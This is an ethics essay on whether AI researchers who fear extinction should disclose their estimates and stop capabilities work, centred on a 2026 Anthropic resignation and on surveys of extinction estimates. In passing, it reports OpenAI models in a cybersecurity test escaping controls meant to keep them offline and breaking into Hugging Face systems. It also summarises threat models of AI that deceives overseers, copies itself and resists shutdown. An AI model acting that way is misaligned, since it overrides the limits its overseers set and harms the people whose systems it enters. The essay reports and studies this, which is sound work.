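# Must AI researchers who fear human extinction say so and stop speeding it up?

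## The question, and the resignation that made it public

Some of the researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it has a substantial chance of killing everyone. This raises three moral questions: whether they should say so publicly, whether they should stop work that brings the danger closer, and whether they should also do work that reduces it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, traced warnings from inside the industry back to May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely. The issue reached a much larger public on 8 and 9 September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and two colleagues who stayed backed much of what he said.

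### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which engineers feed it enormous quantities of text, images and code. He worked first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Late on Tuesday 8 September he announced his resignation on the social network X. He accused both companies of irresponsibly racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability, and self-improving AI does the research that produces its own more capable successors. Coxon wrote that the builders of AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but he had heard them express fear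 in private. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduced most of the thread.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making its behaviour match what people want) and was not clearly on track to find one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that the 10% figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company forecast.

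Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, then posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that concern increases with seniority. He gave no percentage. He wrote that researchers have methods that can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but none that can robustly align them.

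Coxon and Hubinger both said they feared future systems. In a follow-up post carried in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction and that the worst they can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. But he treated recent hacking as a warning. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reported that such incidents helped spur Coxon to speak.

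His charge against Anthropic was narrower than the phrase "gambling with our lives" suggests. He did not call the safety work at either company fake. Hospodářské noviny's *AI může do konce dekády začít zabíjet lidi* reports that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at many tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

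Coxon also gave up his Anthropic equity. He left after four months, and staff must stay for six before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, though Axios reported that he still holds equity in OpenAI. The loss counts against the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's value shortly before it sold shares to the public. It is evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

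It is harder to establish how many colleagues share the fear. Coxon's remark about private conversations is one person's report, and Marks' remark about seniority is an impression, not a survey finding. Others publicly agreed. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called the view common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But people who reply to a viral post to agree with it are a self-selected group, and Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". The statements show that some well-placed people at these companies hold the belief, which is enough to make the moral questions real.

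Coxon ended by asking researchers who still work at such companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as then asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan read this as a call to follow Coxon's lead. Taken literally, though, Coxon was asking researchers to call for different conditions, not to resign, and a researcher can do either without the other.

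### What the researchers build, and what they fear

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Their research falls roughly into two kinds. Capabilities research, which includes pretraining and the search for faster training methods, makes AI systems more able. Safety research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, or to reveal when they do not. Coxon did capabilities research. Will DePue, a former colleague, said in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else then trained it how to behave. Hubinger and Marks do safety research, so the three differ in their work as well as in whether they stayed.

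An extinction estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction. People in the field often call it p(doom), though some use that term to cover permanent loss of human control as well. Hubinger's 10% was for the death of all humans. Marks' phrase "similarly bad outcomes" is broader, as was the wording of a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

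AI might kill everyone by several routes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure, and autonomous systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown. In the route that most worries Coxon and Hubinger, AI improves AI faster than people can understand or contain the process, until the resulting systems are too capable for anyone to control. This route does not require a machine that is conscious or hates people. As Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explained, an extremely capable system could do great damage simply by being good at achieving a goal that its designers specified badly. Loss of control and extinction are different events, however. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expected people to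 lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

Timelines are the expected time until AI reaches a given level, such as outperforming people at nearly everything. Coxon's timelines are short. According to International Business Times Australia, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A researcher's work can accelerate the risk by shortening timelines or by raising the probability of extinction, and it can do one without the other. A faster training method that every lab adopts may do both, because it leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting AI. A careful lab that speeds up to overtake a reckless one shortens timelines but may lower the probability of extinction, if it really is the more careful of the two.

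That last possibility is close to the labs' own reason for continuing. Marks named two causes, commercial incentives and a belief among developers that they are racing less responsible competitors who would misuse the technology or build it less safely. On this reasoning, if one lab stopped, others would carry on with less care, so the world is safer with the careful lab in front. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported that these rivals include Chinese companies as well as American ones. Coxon accepted that people at Anthropic sincerely reason this way, but he called the result a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. He also told Axios that the fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive.

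Even if the reasoning is sound, it is about what a company should do. Individual researchers need a separate argument, because a lab can hire a replacement for one pretraining researcher who stops, whereas a lab that stops leaves a gap at the front of the field.

### Disclosing, desisting and helping

Coxon first decided only to leave, because he felt he could no longer be part of the work, and later concluded that the resignation itself could be useful. If he had stopped at the first decision, he would have given up capabilities research and told the public nothing. Hubinger and Marks told the public and kept their jobs. If Coxon's account is accurate, the senior people he described stay at their companies and don't tell the public how afraid they are. Coxon was once close to that position himself. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he worried about superintelligence during his years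 in pretraining but assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

A duty to disclose is a moral requirement to tell the people at risk one's estimate of the chance of extinction, or the belief behind it. Everyone is at risk, so speaking frankly with colleagues is not enough. The duty does not require giving a number, as Marks' post shows, or revealing company secrets. Both supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the word, saying he was only stating in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

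A duty to desist is a moral requirement to stop work that accelerates the risk, which is different from a duty to leave an employer. When Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, he resigned from a frontier lab but did not desist, because he kept doing pretraining. A friend had once urged him to move away from pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world. He could have done so by changing teams, without resigning.

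Arguments for this duty rely heavily on the ideas of risk imposition and complicity. Risk imposition is exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that comes from taking part in or assisting what others do. Some researchers reply that their marginal contribution, the difference between what happens with their work and what would happen without it, is small. They often add that they are replaceable, meaning that someone else would do the same work if they did not.

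Besides disclosing their fears and no longer speeding up AI development, researchers can do work that makes extinction less likely, such as safety research or campaigning for a slowdown. This work may be a duty, or it may be what philosophers call supererogatory, meaning morally good but not required, like giving a kidney to a stranger. Marks does safety research at Anthropic in the hope of reducing the chance of extinction. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Coxon left the industry altogether. Nobody can reproach him for that if helpful work is supererogatory, but if it is a duty, he may still owe more than leaving pretraining and giving his warning.

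Past conduct may affect the answer. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the labs who writes as So8res (2026), said he was not confident about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one can build it more safely than competitors. But he was confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. On this view, building the technology obliges people to give help that would otherwise be optional.

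Each of these duties, if it exists, is most plausibly a pro tanto duty, which has real weight but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. Suppose someone on the way to a promised lunch with a friend comes across an injured stranger who needs a lift to hospital. They should drive the stranger, but the promise still counts, which is why they owe the friend an explanation and why a slight inconvenience would not have excused breaking it. Similarly, a researcher might have a duty to disclose, but a promise of confidentiality could sometimes outweigh it. They might also have a duty to desist, which would give way if staying in the job would prevent more danger than the work creates.

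An objection to one of these duties can therefore mean two things. Someone who says "another person would do my job anyway" may mean that they never had a duty to stop, or that they have one but other considerations outweigh it in this case. If the duty is outweighed, the researcher must keep checking whether those considerations still hold, and may owe something to the people at risk in the meantime.

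The question is what follows if a researcher believes that AI has a substantial chance of causing extinction, whether or not the belief is true. Many serious researchers put the chance far lower than Hubinger does, and some put it at effectively zero. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reported that Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but found the account of thinking inside the labs plausible and disconcerting. A reader who agrees with Marcus can still ask what Coxon owed other people, given what he believed. An engineer who thinks a bridge is about to collapse has reason to warn drivers and to stop sending lorries across it, even if an inspection later finds the bridge sound.

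The condition is not always easy to apply, because a researcher can be alarmed about AI without having an extinction estimate to disclose. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied to Hubinger that he did not know his probability of literal extinction. He also called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and thought that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes.

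## What an extinction estimate is, and when it should guide action

An extinction estimate is a personal probability, which expresses how confident someone is that an event will happen. It differs from a frequency, such as the share of heavy smokers who develop lung cancer, which researchers can measure by counting cases. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% considers it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Economists often measure personal probabilities by offering bets, but that doesn't work here because anyone who bet on extinction and won couldn't collect.

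The rules of probability limit what a person can consistently believe. Someone who gives 10% to extinction within a decade cannot consistently give 5% to extinction within a century, since the century includes the decade. But the rules don't determine what number to start from, so one researcher can consistently give 0.01% and another 99%. Only evidence and argument could show which of them is unreasonable.

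### What a figure of 10% leaves open

Hubinger gave both an outcome and a time span with his estimate. Many estimates are less specific. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams gave the highest number, but he may not be the most pessimistic of the three, because his estimate assumes that nobody intervenes.

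A 10% chance of extinction per decade is a much larger risk than a 10% chance per century. At 10% per decade, the chance of surviving a century is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of extinction. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is only about 1% per decade. The real risk would probably not be even, since people who fear superintelligence tend to expect the greatest danger around the time it arrives.

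Estimates also mix outcomes. The survey of 1,580 researchers, for example, counted permanent loss of human power along with extinction. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked the same question in several surveys. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence with current methods, summed up the median answer as roughly a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". That claim is stronger than the researchers' answers support, because the question also covered permanent loss of power. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey cannot separate the two outcomes, and that some evidence suggests literal extinction makes up a small part of the total.

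One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano at 46%. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave that probability to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but gave 20% to most people dying in the same period. Somebody who read only the list could think he considered mass death more than twice as likely as he did.

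An extinction estimate can also depend on how it assumes the rest of the world will respond. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The study asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If current trends continue, the experts thought 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took practical precautions, only five stayed above 10%. These are not extinction estimates, but they show how much the assumed response can change an estimate.

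Suppose a researcher estimates a reassuring 3% risk of extinction because they expect insiders to raise the alarm and governments to act on it. They cannot then use the 3% to argue that they have no duty to disclose their concerns, because the estimate assumes that somebody will speak up.

Finally, a single number doesn't show how confident someone is in it. Axios noted that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hinton's recent remarks are an example. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and that nobody knows how to estimate it.

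### How far researchers disagree

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent randomly received one of three versions of the extinction question. The version with no time limit went to 1,321 people, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

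A second version asked about the same outcome within 100 years, and the median answer was also 5%. The third asked only about cases in which people fail to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. That is odd, because a catastrophe with one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture. The AI Impacts *FAQ* also mentions a study by Karger and colleagues in which respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that, as far as she knows, this very large effect has turned up only once. Still, the second decimal place of a respondent's estimate, or even the first, deserves little trust.

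Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so critics suspected that worried people were more likely to respond. Grace reasonably replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But if people who have barely considered the matter give the same answer as everyone else, the figure may reflect little expertise.

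The next survey in the series, the one of 1,580 researchers mentioned earlier, went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the version of the question with no time limit. Across all three versions, 26% of respondents gave at least a one-in-four chance. About 10% of the people invited replied, and staff at frontier labs were probably under-represented, since their employers publish less than they used to. Of the respondents, 34% were most optimistic about faster development over the next five years, 34% about slower development, and 29% about the current pace. So a 10% estimate doesn't by itself lead people to want a slowdown.

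Forecasters who work with more carefully defined events often give lower numbers. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median estimate of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. By 2050 the figures are 1% and 5%. Such catastrophes include any in which AI kills everyone within five years, so the median estimate for that kind of extinction can't consistently be higher. Hubinger, who puts extinction above 10% within a decade, is far more worried than the typical member of this panel. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that as of March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5%, with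 AI accounting for about three percentage points.

Individual researchers' estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from less than 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, put the chance of extinction in less than a decade above 50%. International Business Times' *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* adds that he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, which suggests he means it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner gave no percentage in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), but expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence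 within two or three years.

Such statements come from people who chose to speak or were chosen to be asked. Irving and Nanda both appear in a set of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are therefore good evidence of those researchers' beliefs but poor evidence of their colleagues' beliefs.

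*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, on how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters, one in which AI is a tool that people can control and switch off, and another in which it is an agent that may develop drives of its own, including a drive to preserve itself. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

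The evidence is thin for Field's suggestion that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, though that may be part of the explanation. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. People who already worry are also more likely to read about the subject. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Each participant also read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, which barely changed their opinions.

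### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that extinction estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Good support for a probability comes either from past cases, such as an insurer's accident records, or from well-tested theory, such as the physics used to calculate an asteroid's path. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no tested theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that looks more scientific with a number attached. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't help much, because success at predicting common events is little guide to skill at predicting extremely rare ones.

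Similar objections followed Coxon's resignation. A *Washington Post* editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, denied that people who work closely with AI have "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A 10% estimate is hard to disprove, since even a safe decade would not refute it.

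The charge about special knowledge is partly right. An argument for extinction has several steps, and lab researchers know more than outsiders about the early ones, especially how fast AI is improving and how much it now helps to build its successors. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so insiders can see evidence on this point that others cannot.

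AI researchers have no such advantage on the later steps. Pretraining a model doesn't teach anyone whether an AI could make a virus that kills everybody. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that an attempt would more likely fail, because so many conditions have to be right at once. Someone who believes AI could cause extinction this way should give weight to the views of biologists as well as those of colleagues.

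Agreement on a figure does not make it well founded either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. The most likely explanation is that the models learned from text in which people often repeat 10%. Human researchers who read the same posts and talk to the same friends may converge in a similar way.

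The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have to act on some probability, whether or not they write it down. Grace makes this point about policy, arguing that rushing a technology and regulating it both rely on a guess about the future. Similarly, a researcher who works on a faster training method is acting as though the danger is low enough to carry on, even if they refuse to name a number.

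I find that reply convincing as far as it goes, though it doesn't rescue any particular number.

Researchers have to decide what to do even with such poor numbers, and the sensible way to decide is to use a range. A researcher who thinks any estimate from 2% to 40% is defensible can check whether the same choice is best at both ends. They need a more precise estimate only if it isn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing about governments. They argue in part that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A researcher who changes teams because of such a belief doesn't restrict anyone else's freedom, so weaker grounds can justify the move.

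### Whether duty follows belief, evidence or fact

Nobody yet knows whether AI will kill everyone, so if researchers' duties depended on that fact, they couldn't know what those duties were. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a case that shows why such duties can't guide decisions. A doctor, Jill, can choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which.

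Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even though she is certain that either B or C would do better. What she ought to do therefore depends on the probabilities and the stakes as they appear to her.

A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% believes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that doesn't justify acting as though it won't. Suppose Jill learned that drug B was 90% likely to cure her patient and 10% likely to kill them. She still shouldn't prescribe it, because a 10% chance of death is too much to risk for clearer skin. Similarly, it could be right to develop AI more slowly, even though everyone may later regard that choice as second best. If AI turns out to be safe, the delay will have postponed its benefits, and if it turns out to be deadly, stopping altogether would have been better.

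That leaves belief and evidence, and someone who reasons badly may believe what their evidence doesn't support. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, distinguished what people ought to do given the facts, given their evidence and given their beliefs. A researcher might raise their estimate of extinction risk to 60% after watching a frightening film, although nothing they know supports that figure. The film would give them a new duty to stop work if duties depend on beliefs, but not if they depend on evidence.

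Each view gets something right. Evidence is the better guide to what people ought to do, because otherwise anyone could acquire or escape a duty by reasoning carelessly. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship, sincerely comes to believe it is safe, and sends it to sea, where everyone aboard drowns. His sincerity doesn't excuse him, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe the ship was safe. A capabilities researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 0% because a higher figure would be bad for their career is in the same position.

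Belief matters more for blame. Someone who stirs sugar into a colleague's tea, believing it is poison, has done something terrible. A researcher who believes their work may kill everyone, and carries on without reconsidering, shows a similar disregard for other people's lives, even if their grounds for the belief are weak.

So a person with a badly grounded belief can go wrong either way, since acting against it shows disregard and acting on it may do pointless harm. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that a person does wrong by going against a mistaken conscience, that following it doesn't always excuse them, and that the way out is to correct the mistake. On this view, the frightened film-goer has a duty to investigate before any duty to resign.

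Researchers who have never looked into the question also have this duty. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This would be harmless in a bystander, but people who build powerful systems have a special responsibility to understand how those systems might go wrong. Most respondents accept that responsibility in principle, since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Worried researchers have as much to investigate. They should read the strongest sceptics and ask themselves what they would expect to see over the next year if their own fears were mistaken.

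The inquiry can't go on forever. A researcher who expects superintelligence in two years and plans to spend two years thinking it over has in effect decided to continue. One way to avoid this is to set a date for deciding and, if it is easy, to move to less dangerous work until then.

### What to do when equally good judges disagree

Any researcher who investigates will meet well-informed people with very different estimates. Suppose that Ana puts the chance of extinction within 20 years at 30%, and her colleague Ben puts it at 5%. They have read the same papers, they are equally good at this sort of reasoning, and they mean the same thing by extinction. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers. Adam Elga and others have defended the equal weight view, on which Ana should give Ben's judgement as much weight as her own. The simplest way to do so is to take the average:

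0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

The reasoning is that one of them has probably made a mistake, and before they compared answers Ana had no more reason to suspect Ben than herself. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each reasoned. If Ana's argument is sound and Ben's contains an error, the evidence still favours her, even if she can't prove it to him. That is true but gives Ana little practical help, since Ben can tell himself the same thing.

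On the equal weight view, Ben also has to change his estimate, from 5% to 17.5%, so the disagreement that lowers Ana's estimate should more than triple his. Expert disagreement, which people often cite as a reason to relax, can therefore be one only for those who started out more alarmed than their peers.

The method of averaging matters too. Some forecasters prefer to average odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ana's odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and Ben's are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.15, or a probability of 13%, which is not far from the simple average of 17.5%. But if Ana's peer estimates 0.01%, as LeCun does, the simple average is 15% and the odds method gives about 0.65%. Neither method is obviously correct, so Ana can't settle what to believe by arithmetic when the disagreement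 is this extreme.

It is also hard to tell who is a peer. Some sceptics have not studied the arguments about superintelligence, and some worried researchers know little about biology or security. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the recent AI break-ins had generally been security incidents, whereas Coxon and Hubinger saw early signs of something worse. Dinaburg also said that alignment looked much harder to work on than his own field. He and Hubinger are experts on different parts of the problem, and Ana should give each man's view the most weight on the part he knows.

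She should also avoid counting one opinion several times. If ten colleagues who estimate 30% all got their figure from the same influential essay, they provide little more evidence than the essay does. Mother Jones describes the groups that worry most about AI extinction as a small world, and two of the prominent people it quotes are married to each other. The same caution applies to a department of sceptics who have never discussed the matter with anyone outside it.

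### Whether there is a threshold

It is hard to believe that anything important changes between an estimate of 9% and one of 11%, especially when the wording of a question can double the median answer. A rule that estimates create duties only above 10% therefore seems hard to justify, although it would make Ana's decision easier, since she would only need to know which side of the threshold she was on.

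The scale of the harm also makes small probabilities matter. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction means 830 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the probability). A 1% chance means 83 million, more than most estimates of the death toll of the Second World War. These figures leave out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and some philosophers think that loss matters far more.

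*The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. A simple version of that calculation gives a threshold. Let G be the value of what people gain if AI goes well, L the value of what they lose if it kills them, and p the probability that it does. Building AI is better than never building it only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so p must be below G/(G + L). Someone who puts p at 10% and thinks the gamble worthwhile must therefore value G at more than a ninth of L.

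But people who hold off on building AI now can usually still build it later, once they understand it better, and then they give up only the benefits of having it sooner. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. By that count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Whether a delay would lower it by that much is disputable, but caution can make sense even for someone who puts the chance of extinction far below 50%.

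This calculation depends on how much an action changes the probability of extinction. A researcher who puts that probability at 90% but can do nothing about it has less reason to make sacrifices than one who puts it at 2% and could halve it, so one person's marginal contribution needs separate treatment. How much the researcher would have to give up also matters. A mechanic who thinks a car's brakes have a 1% chance of failing should tell the driver, even if they wouldn't be obliged to give the driver their own car. Similarly, a duty to disclose may begin at a much lower estimate than a duty to give up a career.

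Calculating expected deaths stops being useful at the very lowest estimates, which are more a way of expressing disbelief than the result of a calculation. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% would still mean 830,000 expected deaths, which would seem to call for serious precautions. But if every tiny guess about extinction created a duty, anyone could demand almost anything by describing a dreadful enough outcome. A researcher can reasonably set aside a danger after looking into it and finding no credible way for it to happen, but someone who has looked into it, still finds it credible and puts the risk at 5% or 30% can't dismiss it on those grounds.

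## Whether keeping an estimate private wrongs anyone

Suppose a researcher has examined the arguments, puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and tells nobody outside the lab. People are usually free to keep their opinions to themselves, so anyone who objects has to explain why this one is different. They might argue that the silence fails to warn people in danger, denies them a say in a risk they bear, deceives them, or is reckless in someone whose own work could do the harm. These objections are separate, so a researcher who hasn't deceived the public may still have failed to warn it.

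### The duty to warn

1. Anyone who knows that other people are in grave danger, and can warn them at little cost, has a duty to do so.
2. A researcher with good grounds for an extinction estimate of 10% knows that everyone is in grave danger.
3. The researcher can warn people at little cost.
4. So the researcher has a duty to warn them.

Premise 1 is hard to reject as a moral claim. Someone on a beach who knows about a dangerous current and silently watches a family wade into it has acted badly. The law is more lenient. Under the traditional common-law rule, the onlooker has no legal duty to the family unless they have a special relationship, such as a lifeguard has with swimmers.

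The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered the staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

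Her parents sued, and the court ruled that they had a case against the therapists. A therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her.

The American Psychiatric Association had objected that therapists' predictions of violence are more often wrong than right. The court replied that some unnecessary warnings are acceptable because of the lives that others may save. In a later case, the Supreme Court of California quoted an example showing that even a very accurate test raises mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. If one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test classifies 95% of people correctly, then among 100,000 people it will pick out 95 killers and 4,995 harmless people. Locking up all 5,090 would be gravely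 unjust, but a warning does far less damage, so it can be right at a much lower probability. For the same reason, it can be right to warn about a 10% chance of extinction.

One of the judges, Stanley Mosk, agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He would not have blamed a therapist for missing a danger that colleagues would have spotted, because he thought the profession had no reliable standard for spotting it. AI researchers have no reliable standard for predicting extinction either, so it is easier to show that researchers who fear it should warn people than that the others should have feared it.

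The ruling has limits. The police officers who released Poddar owed Tatiana no warning, because they had no special relationship with him or her. A researcher has no special relationship with billions of strangers either. But a capabilities researcher helps create the danger, and the law treats people who create dangers more strictly than bystanders. In an earlier case, *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), the state had placed a violent boy in a foster home without telling the foster mother about his past. The court held that those who create a foreseeable danger must warn people who can't readily discover it. That duty fits someone who works on pretraining much better than an academic who only reads about AI.

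The reluctance to blame bystanders is also harder to justify in ethics than in law. The judges in *Tarasoff* called the traditional rule "morally questionable" and said it survived because it is difficult to write a workable law for cases where fifty people might each fail to attempt a rescue.

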